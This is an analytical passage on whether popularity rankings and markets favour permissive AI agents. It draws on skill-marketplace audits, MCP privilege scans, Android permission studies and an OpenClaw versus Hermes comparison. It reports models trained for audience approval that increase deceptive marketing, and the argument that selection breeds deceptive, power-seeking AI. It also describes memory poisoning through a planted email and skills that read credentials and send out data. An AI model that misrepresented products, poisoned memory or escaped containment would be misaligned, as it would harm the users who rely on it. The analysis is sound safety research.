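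The abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it was by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's 6.3-point gain came with a relative rise of 5.7% in misrepresentation. Under the first method, Qwen's sales pitches hardly became more persuasive, gaining 0.08 percentage points, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Some of the harm may therefore come from the training process itself, whatever the audience prefers. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones. Comparing them with models trained on randomly chosen messages as well would help separate the effect of training from that of audience preferences, much as the neutral condition did for Pilgrim and colleagues.

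El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The gain in approval therefore wasn't limited to the simulated audience. As in the arithmetic experiment, though, the models could only write text, and nobody measured whether agents with wider access win more approval.

### Buyers who cannot see the difference

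In the worked example, a direct penalty on permissiveness kept it from rising. Buyers could impose such a penalty by refusing agents with weak containment or by paying more for good containment, but an old argument from economics gives a reason they might not.

The economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 that bad used cars can drive good ones out of the market, because the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" (a bad one) and the buyer doesn't. The same could happen with agents. Suppose a well-contained agent is worth $100 a month to a buyer and costs $80 to provide, while a poorly contained one is worth $50 and costs $40. If half of the agents on sale are of each kind and buyers can't tell them apart, they will pay about $75. The makers of well-contained agents lose $5 a month on every customer, so they leave the market or cut back on containment. Buyers then find only poorly contained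 agents and pay $50. If they could identify a well-contained agent, they would pay $90 for it, and both sides would be better off.

The security researcher Ross Anderson brought this kind of reasoning to computing. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, he argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weakness does. Anderson and Moore later made the connection with lemons explicit, arguing that developers don't get paid for strengthening their code because most users can't tell good security from bad. In *Incentives and Information Security*, Anderson, Moore and colleagues point out that vendors sometimes don't know how secure their software is either. This seems likely for agents, because their developers often build on sandboxes and add-ons that other people wrote.

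Approval prompts make the problem worse because users notice them, but can't tell a leaky sandbox from a secure one until something gets out. The accountant can easily tell which of two agents is more convenient, but she would need a security expert to tell her which is better contained. So she might switch to the agent with fewer prompts without meaning to take a bigger risk.

Open-source harnesses differ from used cars because anyone can read their code and default settings. The difficulty for a buyer is often the time and skill needed to check them, and one competent reviewer can publish the findings for everyone. Many harnesses are also free, so their developers compete for attention and contributors more than for a higher price. The used-car logic still applies if extra work on containment brings developers no extra users.

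*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes two well-known remedies, hiring an independent inspector and "unravelling", in which sellers reveal the truth voluntarily. If makers could prove how well they contain their agents, the best would do so to stand out. The next best would then have to follow, because buyers would assume the worst about anyone who stayed silent. This works only if the proof is hard to fake. Anderson and Moore warn that some evaluation schemes are so badly run that "approved" products are less secure than randomly chosen ones.

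### Wild evolution or breeding?

Some researchers expect selection to produce much worse traits than permissiveness. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits, and will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. He reasons that AI systems vary and compete, that developers keep and copy some more than others, and that in nature this process usually gives selfish species an advantage over those that are altruistic towards other species. He expects companies and governments to compete by adopting the most effective agents they can find and letting those agents make more and more decisions.

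Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by choosing which ones would have puppies. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, because people choose which ones to develop and release, and have every reason to reject those that show signs of selfishness. But they agree that the danger would be grave if selection became blind, with AI systems copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources.

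Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition doesn't have to erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce standards. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. They acknowledge that AI has a far wider range of uses than a reactor and that its workings are harder to understand.

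Boudry and Friederich's objection is persuasive against the prediction that markets will breed selfish machines, but much weaker against the claim about permissive agents, which requires neither selfishness nor blind selection. Breeders who select for one trait can get another by accident, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous during breeding. They also stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have bred some dogs to fight. Users who want an agent to finish the job overnight could likewise produce permissive agents, on purpose or as a side effect.

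The airline example suggests that selection against a bad trait works best when the people choosing can see it. A plane crash is public, and people learn which airline was responsible. But if an agent forwards the accountant's client list to a stranger, she may never find out, and other people choosing an agent almost certainly won't. The lemons argument gives reasons to think that people choosing an agent often can't see weak containment.

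The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think domestication is a weaker safeguard than Boudry and Friederich suggest. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They say the trade in agent templates and open models looks more like an ecosystem, because copying is easy and hobbyists, users and competitors all influence what spreads. Even if a company selects for docility, downstream platforms may select for virality, and markets may reward releasing a product quickly over making it safe.

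Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection by many people without a central plan is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced today's crops and breeds this way. He accepts that people may choose AI systems for harmful qualities, as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but attributes this to human intentions, not blind evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answer that breeding itself can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this worse.

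That trade-off resembles the one between an agent that works all night and one that waits for approval, and it can apply whether the market counts as a farm or a jungle. Boudry's best point here is that many breeders with different tastes should pull agents in many directions, which makes it less likely that one type takes over. But if thousands of people with different needs all choose from the top of the same popular ranking, they are in effect breeding for the same trait, which could weaken that protection.

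## Do more popular agents and add-ons have more authority?

Lande's equation predicts that permissiveness will spread alongside usage only if the two are already correlated. No published study seems to have checked this for whole agents by comparing default permissions at different leaderboard ranks. Researchers have made similar comparisons for skills, for the servers that supply agents with tools and, a decade ago, for phone apps.

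Skills differ in how much of an agent's existing access they use. An invoice-matching skill that the accountant installs may only explain how to lay out a spreadsheet, or it may have the agent open a shell, read her bank password and send data to an outside service.

### What 6,309 skills can reach

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from 2,392 publishers on two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub (OpenClaw's skill registry). The study sampled three popularity bands on each, using GitHub stars for skillsmp and downloads for ClawHub. It left out the most popular skills, which already get plenty of scrutiny, and those that nobody installs.

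In the first stage, static analysis, a language model read every file in a skill without running anything and listed what the skill could do. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, while the researchers recorded the programs it started, the tools it called and its network traffic. A model from a different company assessed most of these recordings.

Pandey and colleagues scored malicious intent and exposure separately. A skill has malicious intent if it seems designed to cause harm. Exposure, rated from zero to ten, is how serious the consequences could be given what the skill can access, whatever its author meant. A backup skill that reads every file and uploads it to the user's own server could have high exposure and no malicious intent.

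Far more skills had high exposure than were judged malicious. Half of the skills could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could read credentials, but only 5.4% received a malicious or suspicious verdict. Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 had a benign verdict. These verdicts seem sound, since the researchers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no missed threats. A marketplace that screens only for malware would therefore let through most of the skills with high or critical exposure.

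### A small rise with popularity

Pandey and colleagues counted a skill as carrying risk if its exposure was at least medium or static analysis found a risky pattern.

| Marketplace and measure | Least popular band | Middle band | Most popular band |
|---|---|---|---|
| skillsmp (stars): carries risk | 35.5% | 38.0% | 42.6% |
| skillsmp (stars): signs of malice | 5.8% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| ClawHub (downloads): carries risk | 62.4% | 68.5% | 69.6% |
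| ClawHub (downloads): signs of malice | 4.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

Risk rises with popularity on both marketplaces. Malice shows no clear trend on skillsmp and is less common among ClawHub's more popular skills.

The standard error of the gap between two bands is roughly how far chance alone would typically move it. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in bands of *n*₁ and *n*₂ skills, it is:

SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

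The gap in risk between the top and bottom bands is 7.1 percentage points on skillsmp (1,533 and 1,234 skills; standard error 1.9) and 7.2 points on ClawHub (500 and 1,272 skills; standard error 2.5). Gaps this large would rarely arise by chance.

But the formula treats every skill as independent evidence. Publishers often reuse their own work, so ten skills from one publisher may provide little more evidence than one. The average publisher has 4.1 skills in the skillsmp sample and 1.7 in the ClawHub sample. In the extreme case where every publisher had exactly that many and all of its skills got the same result, the standard errors would grow to 3.8 and 3.2 points. The skillsmp gap would then fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The problem is worse when some publishers have many more skills than others. The largest publisher has 266 skills, and if they were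 all in skillsmp's top band, they would make up 17% of it. The two marketplaces measure popularity differently but show almost the same gap, which is somewhat reassuring.

Even at face value, the link is weak. The correlation between popularity and carrying risk, between the top and bottom bands, is about 0.07 on each marketplace. The worked example in the previous section assumed a correlation of 0.6, which made permissiveness rise by 0.3 standard deviations per round of copying. With 0.07, it would rise by 0.035. The true link could be stronger, because noisy scores and the missing extremes both tend to weaken a measured correlation.

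The rise may also have little to do with how permissive the working skills are. About half of the sample scored zero for exposure, mostly style guides, reference material and other prose. If popular skills are more often working programs, a larger share of them would carry risk even if those programs were no riskier than less popular ones.

Language models produced most of the scores, and when the researchers scanned 89 skills again, only 84% got the same verdict. Random errors would make the trend harder to see, but a bias could create a false one, for example if popular skills had longer documentation that gave the model more to flag. The scanner also belongs to Metano Labs, which employs three of the paper's authors, and no outside group has evaluated it.

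Leaving out the most popular skills matters because they account for so much of the use. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the top 1% of skills on ClawHub received 21% of all downloads. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check ClawHub's 2,500 most downloaded skills in March 2026, and divided them by download rank into 25 groups of 100. The share of skills with rule violations stayed between roughly 20% and 35%, with no visible trend, and chance alone could produce about that much variation in groups of that size.

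This audit looked mainly for faults, such as hidden backdoors and undocumented behaviour, so it is weak evidence about authority. According to the abstract, over 90% of popular skills fail "rigorous auditing", but in the results 70% pass, most of them with minor findings. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found no malicious behaviour in the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, but up to 9% had patterns that an attacker could exploit.

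### Do other studies agree?

Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 ClawHub skills for signs of twelve kinds of privileged access, such as running commands or reading credentials. Skills with at least one comment showed signs of 2.92 kinds on average, compared with 2.32 for skills with no stars or comments. This is consistent with privileged access rising slightly with popularity, but fewer than 2% of skills had any comments, and a text search tends to find more matches in longer documents.

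*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in an earlier set of 31,132 skills, collected in December 2025. Text patterns and specialised classifiers picked out suspicious skills, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the final decision. On 200 hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of those the system flagged were vulnerable, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones. It flagged 26.1% of the full set. About half of those had only minor problems, such as failing to fix the version of an outside software package. Only 5.2% of all skills had patterns that strongly suggested malice.

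The system flagged 35.2% of skills from repositories with more than 100 stars, compared with 46.1% of less popular ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that community scrutiny gives some protection. But both figures are well above the overall rate of 26.1%, which is impossible if the two groups make up the full set. They may come from a sample of 1,218 skills that the researchers sorted by purpose, of which 38.7% were flagged. The comparison also concerns vulnerabilities, so a popular skill with wide access and careful code would count as safer here but as more exposed in Pandey and colleagues' data.

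Tool servers give a clearer result, although the paper that reports it draws the opposite conclusion. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that supplies those tools. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned the code of 2,562 MCP servers for functions that handle files, use the network or control the system, for example by starting other programs. It reports that servers with 0–10 stars together made 1,837 calls to these functions, far more than popular servers did, and concludes that popular servers are more conservative.

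However, the totals in their table of star ranges add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers in the study. The columns for each kind of function also add up to the numbers of affected servers reported elsewhere in the paper. So the table almost certainly counts servers, and unpopular servers dominate it because there are so many of them. Dividing each count by the number of servers in its star range reverses the conclusion:

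| GitHub stars | Servers | Control the system | Handle files | Use the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 45% | 20% | 59% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 47% | 24% | 48% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 68% | 52% | 47% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 91% | 62% | 68% |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

System and file functions become much more common as stars increase, while network use dips before rising. The first and third rows differ by 23 points in system functions, about six times the standard error of the difference. But popular repositories probably contain more code, which makes them more likely to include at least one function of each kind. The scan also can't show how often a server uses a function or whether anything confines it.

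### What skill authors declare

Skill authors can list tools in the main file's header. The agent may use these tools without asking, so the list removes approval prompts. Though it looks like a set of permissions, in at least one major agent it leaves every other tool available.

Pandey and colleagues found that only 12.7% of skills with a readable header declared any tools. Of those declarations, 59% understated what the skill could do, 39% listed access it didn't seem to need, and some did both. Only 22% matched the skill. Skill authors most often left out shell and network access. The format also has no checkable entry for credentials, which are probably what a cautious user would most want to know about.

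If an author leaves the shell off a skill's tool list, the user gets a misleading picture, but the agent may still ask before running commands. Listing a tool the skill doesn't need makes the agent stop asking about that tool. ClawHub authors declared tools nearly twice as often as skillsmp authors (17.7% against 9.9%), but 88% of their declarations understated the skill's reach, compared with 31% on skillsmp. A user who picks the skill with the shortest list could therefore easily get one with wider reach than all the others.

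### The precedent of phone apps

Permissions on Android phones are a better measure of authority because the system enforces them. An app that doesn't list the contacts permission can't read the user's contacts. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (Taylor and Martinovic, 2016) uses seven snapshots of the store taken between October 2014 and June 2016. It counts only the permissions that Android classes as "dangerous", which protect private data such as messages and location.

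Apps with about 10,000 downloads had an average of 2.5 dangerous permissions, and the average rose steadily with downloads to 8.5 for apps with a billion or more. But the least popular apps did not follow this pattern. Among apps that were in the store throughout the study, those with up to 1,000 downloads started with an average of 3.47 permissions, compared with 2.44 for those with between 1,000 and a million.

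Popular apps were also more likely to gain permissions. In a random sample, 18% of apps with more than a million downloads added at least one (37 of 202), compared with 4.6% of the rest (905 of 19,534). Part of the difference may come from popular apps being updated more often, since 86% of apps in the store did not change from one snapshot to the next. Over the 20 months, apps with more than a million downloads went from an average of 5.1 permissions to 5.5, while the averages for the two less popular groups rose by 0.1 or less.

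This is similar to what the claim about agents predicts, since the most widely used software had more access and gained more over time. But the study doesn't show that permissions made the apps popular, or that popularity led developers to add them. It also describes the store as it was ten years ago, and no later study seems to repeat the comparison by downloads. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (2025) reports a different trend. It finds that malicious apps increasingly request fewer permissions to avoid detection, so a short list of permissions is not good evidence that an app is harmless.

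### Does useful software simply need more access?

Taylor and Martinovic suggest that popular apps may have more permissions because they do more. A messaging app with voice calls needs the microphone, and people may prefer it because of the calls. If agents and skills follow the same pattern, popularity and authority would rise together even if none had more access than its job required.

Research on skills gives this explanation some support. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) analysed 26,502 ClawHub skills and found that risk labels were disproportionately common on those that run code, contact outside services or process media. Many of the publishers with the most risky skills were ordinary companies with no sign of bad intent. Liu and colleagues flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, a higher share than in any other category. When they reviewed 60 of those by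 hand, about two-thirds were doing what a legitimate security tool has to do.

Phone apps provide a more direct test. *When Private Information Settles the Bill* used data on 300,000 Android apps from 2012 and 2014 and found that, after accounting for price and functionality, apps with privacy-sensitive permissions had lower demand. So popular apps could have more permissions overall even if users avoid whichever of two similar apps requests more. The finding is good evidence against the idea that users reward access for its own sake. It may not apply to skills, though, because Android then showed users a list of permissions before installation, and most skills have no such list.

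Excess access was still common on phones. *There are Many Apps for That* sorted apps into 2,500 groups with similar functions and found that 43.5% of apps had a comparable alternative that needed fewer permissions. Need therefore can't explain all of the apps' access. The remaining question is whether excess access, and not just total access, rises with popularity.

### Measuring excess authority

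Needed authority is the least access that lets a program do its job, and excess authority is any access beyond that. An agent's job changes with each request, so *SkillScope* (2026) defines excess by task. The same action by the same skill can therefore be necessary for one request and excessive for another. For example, reading bank records is necessary when the accountant asks her agent to match invoices against them, but excessive when she asks it to tidy the invoices' layout.

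Pandey and colleagues report both the authority a skill has and the authority it uses, but the two are hard to compare. Half of their skills could run shell commands, while only about one in twelve were seen to do so in the sandbox. The others may still have needed the shell, because each skill usually ran only once, and one run covers only a few of the things a skill can do. The shell use that was observed could also have come from the agent itself. In a smaller group of skills that the researchers compared with a control run, it appeared in every control run too.

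Agents also use more authority than they need. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which eleven models often chose a more powerful tool than the task required, especially after a failed attempt. If an agent uses an administrator's password to read a file that anyone could open, the password will look necessary in a log of the run. Asking a model to list the permissions it needs isn't reliable either. According to *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), coding agents often leave out permissions they need and include ones they don't need.

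There is sometimes more than one way to give an agent only the permissions it needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) calculated the smallest sufficient sets of permissions for tasks in Microsoft's and Google's online services. About 30–33% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google ones had more than one such set, and the alternatives allowed different operations. Suppose the accountant's agent could confirm a meeting with permission either to send email or to edit her calendar. Neither permission includes the other, so choosing between them requires judging which would do more damage if something went wrong.

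A convincing study would compare agents or skills that do the same job but differ in popularity. It would record the default authority of each, run each on many typical tasks, and remove one permission at a time to see which tasks fail. Suppose a popular invoice-matching skill can read files, run scripts, use the network and send email, but needs only the first three. A less popular rival can read files and run scripts, but needs only to read files. The popular skill would look more permissive in a comparison of totals because it has twice as many permissions, even though each skill has exactly one it doesn't need.

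There appears to be no published study of this kind for whole agents or tool servers. The skill studies can't substitute for one, because their popularity bands contain different mixes of functions. They also can't show whether popular agents ask for approval less often or run without a sandbox, since the harness and its settings control both.

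## What does the contest between OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and sandboxed rivals show?

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are similar open-source personal agents that people host themselves, talk to through messaging apps and leave running on a schedule. In May 2026 Hermes overtook OpenClaw to lead OpenRouter's app ranking, which offers a small test of the claim that rankings favour permissive agents. If the claim is right, Hermes should have fewer limits than OpenClaw.

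### From first place to ninth

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. By 26 August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), which calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Nous Research, an AI lab in New York, launched Hermes Agent in February 2026.

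OpenRouter's pages *OpenClaw* and *Hermes Agent* give each agent's token total for the last 30 days and its daily rank among all apps. OpenRouter also publishes lists of token totals for a single day. The table combines stored copies of these pages with figures from Claw Times, a small news site, and RoboRhythms' blog post *Hermes Agent Just Took OpenClaw's OpenRouter Top Spot* (2026). T means trillion, B means billion, and the ordinals are daily ranks.

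| Date in 2026 | OpenClaw, 30 days | Hermes, 30 days | OpenClaw, one day | Hermes, one day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 18.6T | – | – | – | OpenRouter |
| 4 April | – | – | 822B | 64B | Claw Times |
| 28 April | – | 4.83T (3rd) | – | – | OpenRouter |
| 10 May | 9.17T | 6.35T | 186B | 224B (1st) | RoboRhythms |
| 23 May | 6.95T (2nd) | 8.52T | – | – | OpenRouter |
| 2 September | 4.65T (8th) | 49.9T (1st) | 153B | 1.61T | OpenRouter |
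| 15 November | 13.6T (9th) | 54.4T (1st) | – | – | OpenRouter |
| 24 November | – | 52.9T | 488B | 1.75T | OpenRouter |
| 4 December | 10.5T (9th) | – | – | – | OpenRouter |

RoboRhythms calls the 9.17 trillion tokens OpenClaw's all-time total, but the figure almost certainly covers 30 days, because OpenClaw had already passed 18 trillion five weeks earlier. The daily and monthly numbers are otherwise consistent. In September, for example, thirty days at Hermes's daily rate would come to 48.3 trillion tokens, close to the 49.9 trillion OpenRouter reported.

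Most of OpenClaw's fall came before Hermes passed it. By 4 May OpenClaw had fallen 71% in a month, to 240 billion tokens a day, but it still led OpenRouter's *CLI Agents Rankings*, a list of command-line agents. Its 30-day total on 10 May averages 306 billion tokens a day. A steady decline through April would have given an average of more than 400 billion, so OpenClaw probably lost much of its traffic in the first half of April.

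Most of the traffic OpenClaw lost did not go to Hermes, at least on OpenRouter. Between 4 April and 10 May, OpenClaw's daily usage fell by 636 billion tokens, while Hermes's rose by 160 billion. Even if all of Hermes's gain came from former OpenClaw users, about three-quarters of the lost traffic went elsewhere or disappeared. Headlines about Hermes overtaking OpenClaw therefore describe two events, a collapse at OpenClaw and a rise at Hermes, which may have had different causes.

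OpenClaw fell from second place in May to ninth in November, even though its use nearly doubled from 6.95 trillion tokens to 13.6 trillion, because other apps grew faster. StepFun's Step 5 Preview model accounted for 6.29 trillion of the November total. By 4 December that model's contribution had fallen to 3.03 trillion, and OpenClaw's total had fallen by almost the same amount. Use of all the other models combined hardly changed, going from 7.3 trillion to 7.5 trillion.

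OpenClaw also had a larger share of OpenRouter's traffic in March than Hermes has had since. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) put the platform at about 250 trillion tokens a month in June, nearly three times its March volume. That implies somewhat under 90 trillion in March, of which OpenClaw had roughly a fifth. Hermes's 54.4 trillion tokens in November are about 7% of OpenRouter's October volume. Hermes doesn't lead every day either, as Claude Code processed more tokens on 24 November.

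OpenClaw had more GitHub stars than Hermes in early September, about 389,000 to 243,000, according to ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026), a machine-written summary of a blog post. Yet Hermes was processing nearly eleven times as many tokens at the time. People rarely remove a star when they stop using a project, so the counts still include stars given during the enthusiasm of early 2026.

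### What each agent may do by default

Nous Research publishes detailed documentation of Hermes's limits. For OpenClaw, the fullest point-by-point account is OpenClaw (2026), a comparison of the two agents. The OpenClaw project wrote it after reviewing Hermes's source code on 27 August, and as a competitor it has a reason to dwell on Hermes's gaps. But the comparison also states that OpenClaw's own sandbox is off by default, which is more credible because it doesn't help OpenClaw.

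| Default | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Command approval | Fixed rules on tools; approval layers are optional | A second model reviews flagged commands and asks the user if unsure |
| Sandbox | Off | Off |
| Unattended jobs | No default stated in its comparison | Refuses flagged commands |
| Plugins | Run inside the agent, without a sandbox | Run inside the agent, without a sandbox |
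| Memory writes | Records where each memory came from and limits what enters | Writes without asking and keeps no record of the source |

Hermes prompts the user about only some risky commands. According to Nous Research's *Security*, Hermes compares each command with a list of risky patterns, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. When a command matches, a second language model approves it if the risk seems low and refuses it if the danger seems real, so the user gets a prompt only in doubtful cases. If the user doesn't answer within five minutes, Hermes refuses the command. A few catastrophic commands, such as wiping the whole disk, stay blocked whatever the user chooses. Everything else on the list runs without prompts if the user switches on "YOLO mode", Hermes's version of auto-approve.

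The checks also have a large gap. Suppose the accountant sits at her computer and asks Hermes to tidy a folder of old invoices. Hermes reviews the model's output if it is a shell command that deletes the folder, but a Python script that deletes it with Python's own functions runs with no prompt. In a messaging app, Hermes would ask her to approve the whole script first.

By default, neither OpenClaw nor Hermes Agent isolates the commands it runs. Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* describes Hermes's command rules as "a guardrail against an honest-but-wrong agent" and tells users who need containment to run commands in an isolated environment. One option is Docker, which runs programs in a container, a type of sandbox. Hermes then skips its dangerous-command checks because the container protects the rest of the machine, so it interrupts the user less while being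 better confined. Some credentials are still exposed, because Hermes automatically passes those a skill declares into the container, where a badly behaved program could read them and send them out.

Hermes's clearest advantage is in unattended jobs. If a scheduled job reaches a flagged command, Hermes blocks the command and the model has to find another way. OpenClaw acknowledges this in its comparison, but adds that Hermes may auto-approve commands in some other unattended sessions. Nous Research's newer documentation gives refusal as the default for requests from other programs too, so the company may have closed that gap after August. OpenClaw can start a separate session with restricted tools for incoming email, but the user has to configure the restrictions.

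OpenClaw seems to handle memory more carefully than Hermes, at least as the project describes it. Both agents save facts for later sessions, which gives attackers a way to plant false ones. A stranger might email the accountant that a supplier has changed banks, and her agent could save the new account number and use it weeks later. With Hermes's built-in memory, she would struggle to find out where the number came from. OpenClaw records which session each memory came from and lets the user delete everything that came from that session.

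Hermes has stronger default checks on commands, OpenClaw has stronger checks on memory, and neither turns on a sandbox by default. The change of lead therefore doesn't fit the simple prediction that the agent with fewer limits wins. If anything, the agent with stronger checks on commands won. This is weak evidence, though, because the documentation describes versions from August onwards, and the defaults in May may have been different.

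### Use after vulnerability disclosures

Publicity about security flaws could directly penalise permissiveness and keep it from spreading. The blog RoboRhythms reports that OpenClaw received nine CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) within four days in March 2026, one with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. It doesn't give the exact dates, so usage in the days just before and after cannot be compared.

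Even so, OpenClaw's use clearly rose over the period. It used 18.6 trillion tokens in the 30 days to 2 April, an average of 620 billion a day, and two days later the daily figure was 822 billion, a third higher. If the disclosures drove people away, new use more than made up for it, though OpenClaw might have grown faster without the disclosures.

The collapse in April could be a delayed reaction, for instance if companies took a few weeks to ban the software. But people frightened by a severe flaw would probably stop using it within days, and several other explanations fit the same dates. According to its documentation, OpenRouter's data service lets anyone with an account request app totals for a chosen date window. A researcher with the exact disclosure dates could compare OpenClaw's tokens in the week before and after each one, using other agents' totals to allow for platform-wide changes.

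Security flaws have been reported in Hermes too. OpenClaw's comparison cites outside CVE records for Hermes, including one to which the vendor reportedly did not respond. It also cites a user's audit of an early version that rated four findings critical. These reports were public by late August. Hermes's 30-day total then rose from 49.9 trillion tokens in early September to 54.4 trillion in mid-November, so there is no sign that they caused a lasting drop in usage.

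A count of published flaws would be a poor way to compare the two agents' security. OpenClaw posts security advisories on its GitHub repository, while Hermes had none on its own when OpenClaw reviewed it. A project that looks for flaws and reports them can have a longer list than one that doesn't. If users did punish an agent for its published flaws, they might be punishing the more open project.

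### The isolated rivals

NanoClaw, ZeroClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw emphasize isolation more than OpenClaw does. If many users wanted isolation, one of these rivals might have taken a sizable share of OpenClaw's traffic.

ZeroClaw had far less traffic than OpenClaw in the spring. OpenRouter's *Personal Agents Rankings*, with totals that match late March, listed OpenClaw at 797 billion tokens, Hermes at 14 billion and ZeroClaw at 240 million, which put OpenClaw's traffic at more than 3,000 times ZeroClaw's. CodeSOTA's *ZeroClaw* (2026) ranked ZeroClaw 96th among OpenRouter's apps on 14 April, with 4.2 billion tokens in 30 days. Its shares for individual models add up to more than 100%, so the total may be off, but no plausible error would close the gap with OpenClaw.

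NanoClaw and NemoClaw don't appear on OpenRouter's list, but this is weak evidence about their popularity because apps join voluntarily. A product that runs OpenClaw inside its own sandbox could also send its traffic under OpenClaw's name, and OpenRouter would then count sandboxed use as use of the permissive original.

The same problem affects Hermes. Someone who runs it in Docker is using a contained agent, but the ranking combines those tokens with everyone else's. Hermes processed 4.83 trillion tokens in the 30 days to 28 April. If one in a thousand of them came from installations in containers, contained use of Hermes exceeded all of ZeroClaw's traffic in CodeSOTA's snapshot. Demand for isolation could be hundreds of times greater than ZeroClaw's rank suggests without changing the list.

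A small total in March doesn't show that users reject isolation either. Hermes had less than 2% of OpenClaw's tokens then but took first place within about six weeks. ZeroClaw was also far less well known than OpenClaw, which alone could explain its rank.

### Other reasons for the change of lead

Hermes may use more tokens than OpenClaw for the same work. Some users have complained that it does, according to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*. When Hermes overtook OpenClaw on 10 May, its lead was only 20%, which this inefficiency could explain if Hermes needed 1.2 times as many tokens per task. To explain the September gap, Hermes would have needed nearly eleven times as many, which is hard to believe.

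OpenClaw's users could also have cut their token use without leaving. Always-on agents wake regularly, often every few minutes, to check for work, and each check costs money. *OpenClaw vs Hermes* (ryanalberts, 2026) describes a light monitoring setup that cost about $360 a month. Users in the discussions it collects recommend waking the model only when a simple script finds something, and sending routine checks to cheaper models. One of them claimed to have cut costs by about 80% in an afternoon. OpenClaw's daily tokens fell by 77% between 4 April and 10 May. There is no evidence that its users all made such changes at once, but a fall of that size is possible even if nobody gives up the agent.

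Model prices can quickly reorder the list. When Z.ai temporarily made its GLM-5 model free, Kilo Code overtook OpenClaw for a day for reasons unrelated to its permissions. It processed 313 billion tokens, 222 billion of them through GLM-5, according to AIgazine, a minor news site. OpenClaw also benefited from a free model in May, which provided 755 billion of its tokens that month, according to OpenRouter's *Top Models Used by OpenClaw* (2026). The end of a free offer could cause a fall as steep as the one in April.

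Prices do less to explain why Hermes stayed ahead. In mid-November, seven of Hermes's ten most-used models were also in OpenClaw's top ten. Two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 39% of Hermes's tokens, while Claude Opus 5.5 produced 2.4%. Both agents could use the same cheap models, so the rapid growth of those models should have raised both agents' totals. Instead, between late May and early September, Hermes's 30-day total rose almost sixfold and OpenClaw's fell by a third.

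Providers' rules affect how much of an agent's use reaches OpenRouter. According to ryanalberts, on 15 June one provider again let subscribers use outside agents, but moved that use to a separate pool of credits worth $20–$200 a month, billed at the normal rate per token. Under a flat-rate subscription, a user can leave an agent running all night at no extra cost. When they pay per token, some users will switch to cheap models on OpenRouter, and others will run their agents less. The June change came too late to explain events in May. Earlier restrictions may have mattered, but they would have affected both agents.

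Better memory and easier upkeep are more plausible reasons to prefer Hermes itself. Hermes writes new skills from its own experience and refines them, which *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* treats as its main distinction. Claw Times reports that by 10 May some coverage was already presenting Hermes as the more stable choice. ClawBeat's *Hermes vs. OpenClaw* (2026), another machine-written summary, describes one operator who ran both agents and kept Hermes. Hermes took about 90 minutes to set up, while OpenClaw took two hours plus a lot of debugging and kept having memory failures. The operator had already learned OpenClaw before trying Hermes, so the setup times aren't quite comparable.

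OpenClaw may also have grown too fast to stay reliable. Its developers made more than 80,000 changes to the code in about nine months, or nearly 300 a day. They also reviewed the outside packages that OpenClaw depends on and removed some from its core, mainly because of attacks on other projects' packages. So many changes make it more believable that users ran into bugs, though neither fact proves that the software was bloated.

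These explanations can combine. A person might leave OpenClaw because it keeps forgetting things, choose Hermes for its skills, and run it on a cheap model that makes longer jobs affordable. Their token usage would shift from OpenClaw to Hermes and grow, even though permissions played no part in the decision.

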